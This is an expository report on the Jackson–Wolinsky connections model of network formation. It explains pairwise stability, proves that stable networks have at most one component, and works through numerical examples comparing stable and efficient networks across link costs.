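# Why identical players form empty or connected networks: stability in link-formation games with complete information

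## Links, payoffs and stability: the basic model

A link-formation game is a mathematical model in which players choose whom to connect with, and each player's payoff depends on the network their choices produce. Economists use these games to study friendships, research partnerships between firms, trade agreements between countries and the contacts through which people find jobs. *A Survey of Models of Network Formation* (Jackson, 2003) introduces the field with the sociologist Mark Granovetter's finding that more than half of the residents he surveyed in a Massachusetts town had got their jobs through social contacts. If contacts matter that much, it also matters which ones people keep up and whether the resulting network leaves anyone cut off.

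Much of this literature builds on the model in Jackson and Wolinsky's *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (1996). In its simplest form, the players are identical and know all the payoffs, and each link has a cost for both players it connects. One of the first results is that a stable network never contains two separate groups of linked players. People usually shorten this to "identical players form an empty network or a connected one", but the result also allows a single linked group alongside players with no links.

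### Where the model came from

The idea of adding a network to a game comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups of players divide what they can earn together. In *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977), Roger Myerson used a network to record which players could communicate. A group could earn its joint value only if paths in the network connected its members. As Jackson explains, the shape of the network made no other difference, so three players in a line earned as much as three in a triangle.

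The next step was to let the players choose the links. *Endogenous Formation of Links Between Players and of Coalitions* (Aumann and Myerson 2003, first published in 1988) opens with an example of three players. One player alone earns nothing, any two can earn 60 together, and all three can earn 72. Suppose players 1 and 2 meet first. They take 30 each and don't invite player 3, because doing so would give all three equal bargaining positions and leave each expecting only 24. Player 3 is left out, and the group earns 12 less than it could.

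Aumann and Myerson modelled link formation as a sequence of moves, with pairs of players deciding in a fixed order. Jackson points out that this game is hard to analyse beyond very simple examples, and that the order of the pairs can change the outcome. Jackson and Wolinsky dropped the sequence and asked which networks would survive once in place, if self-interested players could form new links and cut old ones. They let the value of a network depend on its exact shape, including what the links cost. They also asked whether stable networks are efficient, meaning that they have the largest possible sum of payoffs, and often they are not.

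### Players, links and networks

A player is any decision-maker, such as a person, a firm or a country. A link is a relation between two players. In this model it is either present or absent and has no strength or direction, so if player 1 is linked to player 2, then player 2 is linked to player 1. A network is the set of links present among a fixed set of players. Three players have three possible links and therefore 2³ = 8 possible networks. Ten players have 45 possible links and about 35 trillion possible networks, which is why theorists look for general arguments instead of checking each case.

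A path is a chain of links from one player to another. The distance between two players is the number of links in the shortest path between them, or infinity if no path exists.

An isolated player has no links. A component is a group of two or more players who can all reach one another along paths of links but cannot reach anyone outside the group. The empty network has no links. A connected network has a path between every two players, so nobody is isolated. The complete network has a link between every two players. A star has one central player linked to each of the others, and no other links.

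Papers differ over whether an isolated player counts as a component. Jackson and Wolinsky do not count one, but *Position-specific Information in Social Networks* (McBride, 2006) treats a lone player as a component of size one. This report uses Jackson and Wolinsky's definition from here on. Under that definition, the shorthand "empty or connected" can be wrong for a network with a single component. For example, a network of five players, with three in a line and two without links, has one component but is neither empty nor connected.

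### What a player earns

Jackson and Wolinsky call their example the connections model and describe it as a model of social communication. A player benefits from direct partners, benefits somewhat less from partners of partners, and so on outwards, but pays only for the links he or she personally holds. Two numbers describe the trade-off. The decay factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the share of value that survives each step of distance. The link cost c is what each of the two ends pays for a link. Player i's payoff in network g is

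uᵢ(g) = Σ δ^d(i,j) − c · nᵢ(g)

where the sum runs over all other players j, d(i,j) is the distance from i to j, and nᵢ(g) is the number of links i holds. A player whom i cannot reach adds nothing to the sum. In a chain of four players, 1–2–3–4, player 1 earns δ from player 2, δ² from player 3 and δ³ from player 4, and pays c once. With δ = 0.5 the benefits come to 0.875.

Three features of this formula matter later. Players benefit from links whose costs fall on others, so player 1 in the chain gets 0.375 from players 3 and 4 without contributing to the links that reach them. Only the shortest path counts, so a second route of the same length adds nothing. There is also no crowding, so having ten other partners would not reduce player 2's value to player 1. It would increase that value, because player 1 could reach those partners through player 2. Jackson and Wolinsky mention crowding as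 an extension but do not pursue it in this model.

The general version allows a separate value and a separate cost for every pair of players. The symmetric version sets every value to 1 and every cost to c. (The 1996 article prints the subscripts for the values the wrong way round here.) According to the article, the results do not require geometric decay and can be adapted to any benefit that does not rise with distance. One such variant counts only direct partners and partners of partners.

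Players in this basic version cannot pay each other, so a link that would benefit one player greatly but leave the other slightly worse off does not form.

### When a network is stable

Forming a link takes the consent of both players, and either of them can cut it alone. Jackson and Wolinsky turn this into a definition with two conditions. A network g is pairwise stable if:

1. no player would gain by cutting any one of his or her links; and
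2. no two players without a link could add one that makes one of them better off and does not hurt the other.

The network g − ij is g with link ij removed, and g + ij is g with link ij added. The first condition requires uᵢ(g) ≥ uᵢ(g − ij) and uⱼ(g) ≥ uⱼ(g − ij) for every link ij in g. The second requires, for every link ij not in g, that if uᵢ(g + ij) > uᵢ(g) then uⱼ(g + ij) < uⱼ(g).

Under the second condition, a link forms if one player strictly gains from it and the other is indifferent. Suppose δ and c are both 0.5, players 1 and 2 have a link, and player 3 is isolated. A link between 2 and 3 would give player 3 a gain of 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25 and player 2 a gain of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Under the Jackson–Wolinsky rule, player 2 accepts the link, so the original network is not stable. Under a weaker rule, where both players must strictly gain, it is stable. Herings, Predtetchinski and Seel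 (2026) use the weaker rule in *The Expected Number of Pairwise Stable Networks*. The choice makes no difference in their model, because they draw payoffs at random from a continuous distribution and exact ties have probability zero.

Nash equilibrium, the standard concept of game theory, requires only that no single player can gain by changing his or her own choice. This is too weak a test for link formation, because creating a link takes two players. In a simple game Myerson proposed in 1991, all players simultaneously name the partners they want, and a link forms when two players name each other. As Jackson observes, everybody naming nobody is always a Nash equilibrium of that game, however valuable the links would be, since no one can create a link alone. Pairwise stability avoids this problem by letting two players act together.

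Pairwise stability is still a lenient test. It considers only one link and at most one pair of players at a time, so a network can pass even if a player would gain by cutting three links at once, or if a larger group would gain by rearranging its links. Hellmann's *Pairwise Stable Networks in Homogeneous Societies with Weak Link Externalities* also uses a stricter notion, pairwise Nash stability, under which a player may cut any number of links together. Leniency is an advantage for a result that rules networks out, because if no pairwise stable network has two components, then no network that passes a stricter version of the test does either.

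How many networks pairwise stability rules out depends on the payoffs. Herings and colleagues gave every player an independent random payoff for every possible network. With three players, the empty network is then pairwise stable with probability 46%, any particular one-link network with 18%, any particular two-link network with 7% and the complete network with 4%. The probability falls as links are added because either player can cut an existing link, whereas both must agree to add a missing one. As the number of players grows, the number of stable networks goes to infinity, but their share of all networks goes to zero. So when the connections model yields narrow predictions, they depend on its payoffs and don't follow from the definition of stability alone.

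### Three players in a line

Let δ = 0.5 and c = 0.3, and suppose player 2 is linked to players 1 and 3, who are not linked to each other. Player 2 gets 0.5 from each partner and loses 0.3 on each link, for a payoff of 0.40. Players 1 and 3 each get 0.5 from player 2 and 0.25 from each other at distance two, and lose 0.3 on their single link, for a payoff of 0.45 each.

The line is pairwise stable. No player would cut a link, because an end player who did so would be isolated and earn 0, and the centre would drop to 0.20. The two ends would not add the missing link either. It would raise the value each gets from the other from 0.25 to 0.5, a gain of 0.25, but it would cost each of them 0.30, so both would fall to 0.40.

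With only eight networks to look at, the other cases are quick to check.

| Network | Payoffs | Sum | Stable? | A change that somebody wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | No | Any two players link and earn 0.20 each |
| One link (3 versions) | 0.20, 0.20, 0 | 0.40 | No | The outsider links to either player: the outsider rises to 0.45, the new partner to 0.40 |
| Line (3 versions) | 0.45, 0.40, 0.45 | 1.30 | Yes | None |
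| Complete | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 1.20 | No | Any player cuts a link and rises to 0.45 |

At these numbers the line is the only stable shape, and it is also the efficient one. Other link costs give other answers.

In Aumann and Myerson's example, two players kept the third out because admitting player 3 would have shrunk their shares from 30 to 24. In the one-link row here, nobody has to divide a fixed sum with the third player, and both members of the original pair gain when one of them links to that player. The one who forms the link goes from 0.20 to 0.40, and the other, who has no new link cost, goes from 0.20 to 0.45.

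### What "homogeneous" and "complete information" assume

Payoffs are homogeneous when they depend on a player's position in the network and not on who the player is. Formally, any relabelling of the players relabels their payoffs in the same way, a condition that Hellmann calls anonymity and describes as a standard assumption of the field. Players in different positions can still earn different amounts. In the line, the centre earns 0.40 and the ends earn 0.45, but the two ends must earn the same because their positions mirror each other, and any other player put at the centre would also earn 0.40. So if one line is stable, the other two are too, and the theory does not predict which player ends up in the worst position. In the connections model, homogeneity means that the same δ and c apply to every pair.

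Complete information means that every player knows the network and the value and cost of every possible link. Jackson and Wolinsky build this into their definition of stability rather than listing it as a separate axiom. The definition compares a player's true payoff now with the true payoff after a change, so it describes behaviour only if players can work out both. McBride distinguishes between seeing who has links to whom and knowing what each person is worth as a contact. Both matter even in the line. Player 1's link to player 2 brings in 0.75, a third of which comes from the link between players 2 and 3. If player 1 could not see that link, player 1 would value the contact at only 0.5.

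Later papers describe the assumption slightly differently. *Reputational Learning and Network Dynamics* (2015) groups the model with those in which agents know each other's qualities perfectly. *Stable and Efficient Structures in Multigroup Network Formation* (2020) lists homogeneity and common knowledge of the current network as assumptions. The two conditions probably don't require common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the network, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Players can decide whether to make a change if they can calculate their own payoffs before and after it.

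*Dynamic Network Formation with Foresighted Agents* (2015) describes the players of the 1996 model as myopic, meaning that even with complete information they judge a change by its immediate effect and ignore how others will respond. In the three-player line, if player 2, the centre, thought further ahead, they might cut the link to player 3 and accept a fall in payoff from 0.40 to 0.20, in the hope that player 3 would then link to player 1. Player 1 would become the new centre, and player 2, now at an end, would earn 0.45.

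## Why two separate groups cannot both be stable

Jackson and Wolinsky prove that a stable network has at most one component by comparing an insider, who already has a link to some player, with an outsider from another group, who could form a link to the same player. The outsider would gain more from that link than the insider does, so if the insider finds it worth keeping, the outsider finds it worth forming. With two separate groups, the comparison applies in both directions, so the players at both ends of a link between the groups want it.

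We can call this the replacement argument because it puts the outsider in the insider's place, although the insider keeps the old link and the outsider adds a new one.

### Two pairs in numbers

Suppose players 1 and 2 are linked, players 3 and 4 are linked, and there are no other players. Let δ = 0.5 and c = 0.45. Each player gets 0.5 from their partner, minus 0.45 for the link, which leaves 0.05. Nobody would cut their link, because that would reduce their payoff to 0.

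Now suppose players 2 and 3 consider linking. Player 2 would get 0.5 from player 3 and 0.25 from player 4, who would be two steps away, minus another link cost of 0.45. The net gain of 0.30 would raise player 2's payoff from 0.05 to 0.35. Player 3 is in the same position and would also gain 0.30, so both agree to link, and the two pairs become a line of four.

Player 2's new link to player 3 has the same cost and the same direct benefit of 0.5 as player 4's existing link to player 3. Yet player 2 gains a net 0.30 from the new link, while player 4 gains only 0.05 from the existing one. The difference is δ² = 0.25, the value to player 2 of reaching player 4 indirectly through player 3. Player 4 gets no such extra contact because player 3 has no other partner.

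Players 1 and 4 gain even more than the two who form the link. Each gains 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 and has no added link cost, so their payoffs rise to 0.425 each. The sum of all four payoffs rises from 0.20 to 1.55.

Changing the link cost doesn't rescue the two pairs. It only changes the reason why they are unstable.

| Link cost | Worth of a link within a pair | Worth of a new link between the pairs | What happens to the two pairs |
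|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.30 | Players 2 and 3 want to link |
| 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.15 | Players want to cut their old links, and 2 and 3 also want to link |
| 0.80 | −0.30 | −0.05 | Players want to cut their old links |

The two pairs are stable only if a link within a pair is worth at least 0 and a link between the pairs is worth at most 0. No link cost satisfies both conditions, because a link between the pairs is always worth 0.25 more than a link within a pair.

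### The proof

The general proof uses the same comparison for groups of any size and shape. Suppose a network g is pairwise stable and has two components. Take any link ij in one component and any link kl in the other. Players j and k will want to connect. Write Δᵢ(ij) for the amount that link ij adds to player i's payoff, after its cost, given all the other links.

1. Player i does not want to cut the link to j, so Δᵢ(ij) ≥ 0. This is the first condition of pairwise stability.

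2. Player k would gain more from a link to j than i does. Both would pay c, so only the benefits need comparing:
   - From j, player k would get δ. The link gives player i at most δ from j, and less if i could still reach j by a longer route.
   - From any other player x in that component, k would get δ^(1 + d(j,x)), because k would first step to j and then travel from j to x. The link gives player i at most that much from x, and nothing if i has another route to x that is just as short.
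   - From i, player k would get δ², because i is two steps away through j. Player i has no matching benefit.

The link to j does not change player k's distances within k's own component, since it creates no shortcut there. Adding up the benefits gives Δₖ(jk) ≥ Δᵢ(ij) + δ² > 0.

3. The same comparison works from the other side. Player l keeps the link to k, so Δₗ(kl) ≥ 0. Player j would get from k everything that l gets through that link, plus at least δ² for reaching l. So Δⱼ(jk) ≥ Δₗ(kl) + δ², which is also greater than 0.

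4. Players j and k have no link, and both would gain by adding one. That violates the second condition of pairwise stability, so g cannot be stable after all.

The choice of ij and kl was arbitrary, so the conclusion is stronger than the theorem requires. If nobody in two separate groups wants to cut a link, then any player in one group and any player in the other would both gain from linking to each other. Between two groups of five there are 25 possible links, and adding any one of them would benefit both players it connects.

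Both players gain strictly, so the theorem also holds under the weaker rule that Herings and colleagues use.

Step 3 works only if player k has a partner. An isolated player has none, so j is not guaranteed to gain from the link. The theorem therefore allows isolated players alongside a linked group.

### How large the margin is

The margin is δ² when j is player i's only partner, as in the two pairs. The margin is larger when i has other partners, because k would also gain from reaching them.

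The margin comes entirely from indirect contacts, so it shrinks quickly as δ falls, from 0.25 when δ is 0.5 to 0.01 when δ is 0.1. *Optimal Network Design under Node Failures* (Lombardi, Ciardiello and Liu, 2026) notes that only direct connections have value as δ approaches 0. The theorem holds for any positive δ, but when δ is very small, a slight inconvenience in forming a link could keep two groups apart.

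Two circles of five players show how large the margin can get, and that the theorem does not depend on low link costs. Suppose δ is again 0.5 but c rises to 0.55, so that a link costs more than its direct benefit. A separate pair would now break up, but a circle of five can survive because each link also gives access to other members. Each player has two direct partners and two players at distance two, and earns 1 + 0.5 − 1.1 = 0.40. A player who cut one link would be at the end of a line of five and earn 0.9375 − 0.55 = 0.3875, which is 0.0125 less. A link across the circle would bring one player from distance two to distance one, a gain of 0.25 at a cost of 0.55. If these five were the only players, the circle would therefore be stable.

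If there is a second circle of five, neither circle is stable. A player who links to someone in the other circle gets 0.5 from that player, 0.25 from each of two players and 0.125 from each of the last two. These benefits total 1.25 and the link costs 0.55, so the player's payoff rises by 0.70, from 0.40 to 1.10. A link within the circle adds only 0.0125 to an insider's payoff, and the gap between the two gains is far more than δ². The gains differ because an insider who cuts a link can still reach everyone by going the other way round the circle, while an outsider needs a link to reach anyone in it.

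The other players have no reason to object to the new link. Jackson (2008) points out in the textbook *Social and Economic Networks* that in models of this kind, added links can only bring players closer together. When the link joins two separate groups, every member of both groups gains, because each can now reach players they couldn't reach before. So two separate groups are unstable, and everyone in them is worse off than they would be with a single link between the groups.

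### What the proof assumes

The proof uses five premises. The two pairs, with δ = 0.5 and c = 0.45, illustrate what each one does.

1. Reaching more players is valuable, or at least never harmful. Step 2 uses this when it adds δ² for reaching i and when it counts every other player x as a benefit to k. Suppose instead that indirect contacts did harm, for instance by passing on an infection, and that each one cost a player 0.10. A link between the pairs would then be worth 0.5 − 0.10 − 0.45 = −0.05, and the two pairs would be stable.

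2. A player does not become less valuable by having other partners. Step 2 counts the full δ from j for player k, even though j already has a link to i and perhaps to many others. This fails in Jackson and Wolinsky's own co-author model, where researchers divide their time between projects and stable networks can contain several separate groups.

3. Every link costs the same, whoever forms it and however many links that player already has. This is why the costs cancel when step 2 compares k with i. It matters even for identical players, because k's link to j is an additional link, while i might have only one. If a first link cost 0.45 and a second cost 0.80, a link between the pairs would be worth 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05, and the pairs would stay separate.

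4. Outsiders value the same things as insiders. Step 2 assumes that whatever i gets from j and the players beyond j, k would get too. If players got only half the usual benefit from members of the other pair, perhaps because of a language barrier, a link between the pairs would bring 0.375 and cost 0.45.

5. Everyone knows what a link would bring. Player i has a link to j and has presumably learned what it is worth. Player k has no such experience, and must know about j's other contacts as well as about j. In the example of the two circles, an outsider who could not see those contacts would value the link at 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05 and turn down a gain of 0.70.

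*The Impact of Incomplete Information on Network Formation with Heterogeneous Agents* (2021) finds that some links form and survive only because players did not know whom they were linking to.

According to Jackson's textbook, the model's critical features are that players have similar payoff functions and that the benefit from an indirect contact depends only on the length of the shortest path. The first feature covers equal costs and values. The second rules out crowding, since the benefit k gets from j depends on how far away j is and not on how many partners j has.

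The theorem still holds when the premises are slightly off, because in the model the player at each end of a link between two groups gains at least δ². For example, if links between groups cost more than links within them, the theorem holds as long as the extra cost to each player is less than δ². Larger departures from the premises can break it, as the numbers above show.

### Other ways for value to fall with distance

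In the basic model, value falls by the same proportion with every step. That is convenient for calculation, but the proof hardly uses it. Let b(d) be the benefit from a player at distance d, whatever its pattern, and let an unreachable player bring 0. Replacing δ^d with b(d) throughout step 2 gives

Δₖ(jk) ≥ Δᵢ(ij) + b(2).

The margin is now the value of a player two steps away. The theorem holds if that value is positive and no contact is harmful. Benefits could fall slowly at first and then collapse. For example, if they were 0.5 at one step, 0.4 at two steps and 0.01 at three, the margin would be 0.4. The argument doesn't require benefits to fall with distance. It works because k, going through j, would be exactly as far from each player beyond j as i is by the same route.

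Jackson's textbook states the theorem for benefits that fall with every step but always stay above 0, and leaves the proof as an exercise. This version comes from work by Francis Bloch and Jackson. The 1996 article requires only that benefits not rise with distance, which is slightly too broad if taken literally. Suppose that only direct partners have any value, so that b(2) = 0. Every possible link is then worth b(1) − c to each end, regardless of the other links. If that amount is positive, everybody links to everybody, and if it is negative, nobody links at all. But if b(1) equals c, no player gains by cutting or adding a link, so every network is stable, including two separate pairs. Any positive value at distance two removes this exception.

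Jackson also discusses a model by Fabrikant and colleagues in which players lose one unit for each step separating them from another player, and an unreachable player counts as infinitely far away. Jackson concludes that a stable network in this model connects all the players. Strictly speaking, the penalty for an unreachable player should be very large but finite. If it were infinite, a player cut off from two groups would gain nothing by joining one of them, because the loss from the other would still be infinite.

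### When distant players have no value

The truncated connections model, a variant that Jackson and Wolinsky introduce briefly, seems to cast doubt on the theorem. In this model, players benefit only from those within some maximum distance D. With D = 2, only direct partners and their partners count. Most of a large group could then be worthless to any given member, so two groups might seem to have little reason to join.

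But the replacement argument depends only on the player at distance two, who still counts under the cut-off. In the two pairs, players 2 and 3 still gain 0.30 each from linking. The cut-off affects only the players at the ends. Player 1, for example, now gains 0.25 instead of 0.375, because player 4 is three steps away.

Jackson and Wolinsky then apply the same argument inside a single component to show that two members of a stable component can never be more than 2D − 1 steps apart, or three when D = 2. Consider five players in a line, 1–2–3–4–5, with D = 2, δ = 0.5 and c = 0.45. The link to player 5 gives player 4 a net benefit of 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05. Player 1 is four steps from player 5 and gets nothing from 4 or 5. By linking to player 5, player 1 would get 0.5 from 5 and 0.25 from 4, a gain of 0.30 after the cost. Player 5 would gain the same from players 1 and 2, so the line is not stable.

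These numbers are the same as for the two pairs because the players are far enough apart that neither already benefits from the contacts the link would bring. In general, a player who links to j benefits from j and everyone else within D − 1 steps of j. If i is at least 2D steps from j, all of these players are more than D steps from i, so i currently gets no benefit from them. Player i therefore gains as much from linking to j as a player in a separate component would.

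Computer scientists have studied a similar model in which one player pays for a link and does not need the other's consent. In *Network Creation Games with 2-Neighborhood Maximization* (de la Haye, Lenzner and colleagues, 2025), players value everyone within two steps equally and place no value on anyone further away. Suppose a connected network is stable against changes by any single player. If a link costs at least as much as one contact is worth, any two players are at most three steps apart. If players instead value contacts up to D steps away and a link costs more than one contact is worth, the limit is again 2D − 1 steps.

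In that model, every stable network is either empty or connected, so no player remains isolated beside a linked group. De la Haye and colleagues take this result from *Stars and Celebrities* (Àlvarez, Blesa and colleagues, 2015), which studies "celebrity games", where players pay for their links and also bear a cost for everyone beyond a critical distance. If player i finds it worth paying for a link to j, an isolated player would gain even more by buying one too, and j's consent is not needed. In the connections model, however, j must agree and pay c as well. An isolated player can offer j only the direct benefit δ, which is not enough if c is greater than δ.

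## What is stable at each link cost

The replacement argument works at every link cost, but it does not determine whether a stable network has any links, what shape it takes or whether it includes everybody. Jackson and Wolinsky answer much of this by comparing the link cost c with two amounts. A player gains δ − δ² when a partner's partner becomes a direct partner, and gains δ from linking to somebody with no other contacts. With δ = 0.5, these amounts are 0.25 and 0.50.

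### When links cost less than δ

Suppose c is 0.20, which is below δ − δ². Two players without a link are at least two steps apart, so each gets at most 0.25 from the other. A direct link raises that to 0.50, a gain of at least 0.25 for a cost of 0.20. Both players want the link whatever the rest of the network looks like, so only the complete network can be stable. It is stable, because a player who cut a link would save 0.20 but lose 0.25.

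When c is below δ − δ², no player can earn more in another network than in the complete network. In a group of n players, a player with k links earns at most k(δ − c) + (n − 1 − k)δ², because everyone who is not a direct partner is at least two steps away. At these link costs, each additional link raises this maximum, so it is highest at n − 1 links, and every player in the complete network earns that amount, (n − 1)(δ − c).

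When the link cost c is between δ − δ² and δ, a direct link to a partner's partner is no longer worth its cost, but a link to a new person still is. Every stable network in this range is connected. No player stays isolated, because linking to an isolated player gives anyone else a positive gain of δ − c, and the isolated player gains at least as much. The single-component result rules out separate groups.

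A star that includes every player is always stable here. With five players, δ = 0.5 and c = 0.45, the centre earns 0.05 on each of its four links, 0.20 in total, and each end player earns 0.5 + 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.80. The centre would lose 0.05 by cutting a link, and an end player would lose its entire 0.80. If two end players linked to each other, each would gain 0.25 in benefits but incur a cost of 0.45. The centre earns the least, but no end player wants to take its place. The end players already earn the most that any linked player can at this cost, because the maximum above now falls with every extra link.

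With three players, the star is the only stable network in this range. With four, the circle is also stable if c is below δ − δ³, and the line is also stable if c is above it. Each end of a four-player line gains δ − δ³ by linking to the other end, because the link brings them from three steps apart to one. At δ = 0.5, the switch comes at c = 0.375. *Evolution of Networks* (2008), a draft chapter for a sociology course, maps the moves between all 11 shapes that a four-player network can take and finds no other stable ones. Which stable network the players reach depends on the order in which they meet.

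### When links cost more than δ

When the link cost c is above δ, a link to a player with no other links costs more than it brings. Two isolated players therefore have no reason to link, and the empty network is stable. According to Lombardi and colleagues, the empty network is stable exactly when c is at least δ, provided that players never fail.

For the same reason, every player in a stable network has either no links or at least two. If player i's only link is to j, then j gets only δ from it, which is less than the link cost c, so j would do better to cut it. This rules out the star and every line. In the variant of the model where players value only their partners and their partners' partners, Jackson and Wolinsky prove the stronger result that no member of a stable group can separate two other members by cutting his or her own links.

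No player in a circle has only one link, and a large enough circle can be stable. In the circle of five from the previous section, with δ = 0.5, each link adds 1.5 − 0.9375 = 0.5625 to a player's benefits, so the circle is stable as long as c is no higher than that. The limit rises to about 0.656 for a circle of six and 0.766 for a circle of seven, because a player who cuts a link has to reach the former neighbour the long way round, which is longer in a larger circle.

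With five players, no other non-empty network is stable above δ. If every linked player has at least two links, a player with three or more gets at most 0.375 from any one link, which is less than the cost. The remaining networks, in which every linked player has exactly two links, are circles, and a link is worth only 0.25 in a circle of three and 0.375 in a circle of four.

### A stable circle with an outsider

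When the link cost c is below δ, every stable network is connected. When c equals δ, every stable network is either empty or connected, because a member of a linked group is indifferent to linking with an outsider and, under the Jackson–Wolinsky rule, accepts the link. When c is above δ, stable networks are not always empty or connected.

Take six players, with δ = 0.5 and c = 0.55. At least three kinds of network are pairwise stable:

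| Network | Payoffs | After cutting a link | After adding a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 each | No links to cut | −0.05 for both players |
| Circle of six | 0.525 each | 0.419 for the player who cuts | 0.35 for both players |
| Circle of five and one isolated player | 0.40 each in the circle, 0 outside | 0.3875 for the player who cuts | Inside the circle: 0.10 for both. With the outsider: 0.35 for the member, 0.70 for the outsider |

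In the circle of six, each player has two partners, two players at distance two and one at distance three. The benefits are 1 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 1.625, and the two links cost 1.10. A player who cut a link would be at the end of a line of six, with benefits of about 0.969 and one remaining link costing 0.55. A new link between players two or three steps apart would add 0.375 to each one's benefits and cost each of them 0.55.

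The circle of five is already stable on its own, and *Evolution of Networks* gives the same figures for it. The sixth player adds only one more possible change, a link to a member of the circle. The outsider would gain a net 0.70 from that link, as much as a player from a second circle would. But the member would refuse it, because the outsider has no other contacts and the link would bring the member only 0.50 at a cost of 0.55.

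By refusing the link, that member avoids a loss of 0.05 but prevents larger gains for the others. The other four members would have gained a combined 0.75 from reaching the outsider without bearing any link cost, and the outsider would have gained 0.70. After subtracting the member's loss, the link would have raised the sum of payoffs by 1.40, from 2.00 to 3.40.

The members would be even better off if the sixth player joined the circle, since all six would then earn 0.525. But a member and the outsider can't make this change alone. If player 1 dropped one neighbour and linked to the outsider instead, the six would form a line and player 1's payoff would fall from 0.40 to 0.3375. Three players would have to act together, with two neighbours cutting the link between them and both linking to the outsider. Pairwise stability does not cover such a move. Under strong stability, a stricter standard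 that Jackson describes, groups of any size can rearrange their links, so the circle with an outsider is not strongly stable.

Adding more outsiders does not change the result. When the link cost is above δ, any network that is stable among some of the players remains stable when isolated players are added, because nobody wants to link to them and they do not want to link to each other. Suppose two outsiders beside the circle of five do link to each other, at a loss of 0.05 each. A member of the circle would now accept a link to one of them, since it would bring 0.50 + 0.25 at a cost of 0.55. But that outsider would then gain by dropping the other, who has no other contacts and so brings only 0.50 for the same cost. After that, the member would gain by dropping the outsider it had accepted.

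### The empty network as a coordination failure

With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.55, no pair of players gains by starting a network. Yet five players who formed all the links of a circle at once would earn 0.40 each. The trouble lies in the stages between:

| Links formed | Network | Payoffs of the linked players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pair | −0.05, −0.05 |
| 2 | Line of three | 0.20, −0.10, 0.20 |
| 3 | Line of four | 0.325, 0.15, 0.15, 0.325 |
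| 4 | Line of five | 0.3875, 0.275, 0.40, 0.275, 0.3875 |
| 5 | Circle of five | 0.40 each |

At every stage before the five-player circle is complete, some player can gain 0.05 by cutting a link. In the pair, either player can. In the lines, the neighbour of an end player can, because the link to that end player costs 0.55 and brings a benefit of 0.50. An unfinished circle therefore tends to lose links from its ends, and the first four links are worth keeping only once the fifth closes the circle.

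Game theorists call this a coordination failure. Two outcomes are stable and every player prefers the same one, but no individual or pair can move the group to it. Jackson observes that players who change one link at a time can get stuck at the empty network even though larger networks would be valuable.

Jackson shows that when c is between δ and δ + δ²/2, the only stable network for four players is the empty one, although a line would make all of them better off. At c = 0.55, the line pays 0.325 to each player at the ends and 0.15 to each in the middle. The middle players would gain by cutting off the ends. Closing the line into a circle does not help, because each player would then earn 0.15 and could get 0.325 by cutting a link. So even if four players agreed to build a line and did so, it would not last, whereas five players who build a circle have no reason to leave it.

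### What Nash equilibrium allows

In Myerson's game of naming partners, often called the consent game, the empty network is a Nash equilibrium at every link cost. For example, it is an equilibrium with δ = 0.5 and c = 0.10, even though any two players would each gain 0.40 by linking.

A network of separate groups can also be a Nash equilibrium. In the two pairs from the previous section, with c = 0.45, no player gains by dropping a partner, and no player acting alone can create a link to the other pair. The single-component result therefore depends on letting two players act together.

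Gilles (2019), in *Building social networks under consent*, concludes from the equilibrium with no links that fully rational players who start without links cannot build a useful network. He argues that such networks form only when players trust each other, which takes a leap of faith. This seems too strong when a link costs less than δ, because both players gain as soon as they link, so they only need to talk to each other. His claim is more plausible when a link costs more than δ, because the first pair in a future circle has a net loss until others join.

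Pairwise Nash stability keeps the Nash requirement and adds moves by pairs. Unlike pairwise stability, it lets a player cut several links at once, and it is generally stricter. *Pairwise-stability and Nash equilibria in network formation* (Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç, 2009) shows that the two select the same networks in the connections model.

A player's links can partly replace each other. In the circle of five, cutting one link lowers a member's payoff by only 0.0125, but cutting both lowers it by 0.40, far more than twice as much. So if a player cannot gain by cutting any single link, they cannot gain by cutting several at once.

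Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç also relate these networks to proper equilibrium, a refinement of Nash equilibrium. It requires each player's choice to remain best when the others occasionally make mistakes, with mistakes that are more harmful to the player making them being much rarer. Apart from exact ties, every pairwise stable network in the connections model can arise in a proper equilibrium. This includes the empty network when the link cost is above δ, so the refinement does not remove the coordination failure.

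### Stable networks and efficient networks

For n players, Jackson and Wolinsky prove that the efficient network, the one with the largest sum of payoffs, is:

- the complete network if c is below δ − δ²;
- a star that includes everybody if c is between δ − δ² and δ + (n − 2)δ²/2;
- the empty network if c is higher than that.

The proof counts links. Consider a component with m players and k links. Each link adds 2δ − 2c to the sum, counting both ends. Each pair without a link is at least two steps apart and adds at most 2δ². The sum is therefore at most

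k(2δ − 2c) + [m(m − 1) − 2k]δ²

When c is above δ − δ², every additional link lowers this limit. A group of m players therefore does best as a star, the only network that connects them with the fewest possible links, m − 1, and keeps every other pair exactly two steps apart. A single star is also worth more than two smaller ones because it creates more pairs at distance two, and it is worth more than no network when c is below δ + (n − 2)δ²/2.

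So "empty or connected" does describe the efficient networks at every link cost. The efficient network never leaves some players outside a linked group, whereas a stable one can. For five players with δ = 0.5, the two compare as follows:

| Link cost | Efficient network | Pairwise stable networks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Complete | Complete |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | Star | Star, circle and possibly others, all connected |
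| 0.50 to 0.5625 | Star | Circle and empty |
| 0.5625 to 0.875 | Star | Empty |
| Above 0.875 | Empty | Empty |

At c = 0.55, the total payoff is 2.6 in the star, 2.0 in the circle and 0 in the empty network. Each of the star's four ends earns 0.70, but the centre loses 0.05 on every link, for a payoff of −0.20. Cutting one link would raise its payoff to −0.15. The star breaks up because the centre ignores how cutting links affects the ends. Moving from the empty network to the circle would recover most of the lost value, but the circle uses five links when four are enough to connect everyone.

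Jackson and Wolinsky describe the non-empty stable networks at link costs above δ as over-connected for this reason. Their example has 16 players, with δ = 0.9 and c = 1. The players form a tetrahedron, with one player at each of the four corners and two along each of the six edges. This network has 18 links, while a star connecting the same players would need 15.

The tetrahedron is pairwise stable. Its least valuable link joins a corner player to a neighbour on an edge, and it is still worth 0.13 to the corner player after the link cost. Without it, that player would need eight steps to reach the neighbour. The best available new link would join players in the middle of opposite edges, who are five steps apart, but each of them would lose 0.17 by adding it.

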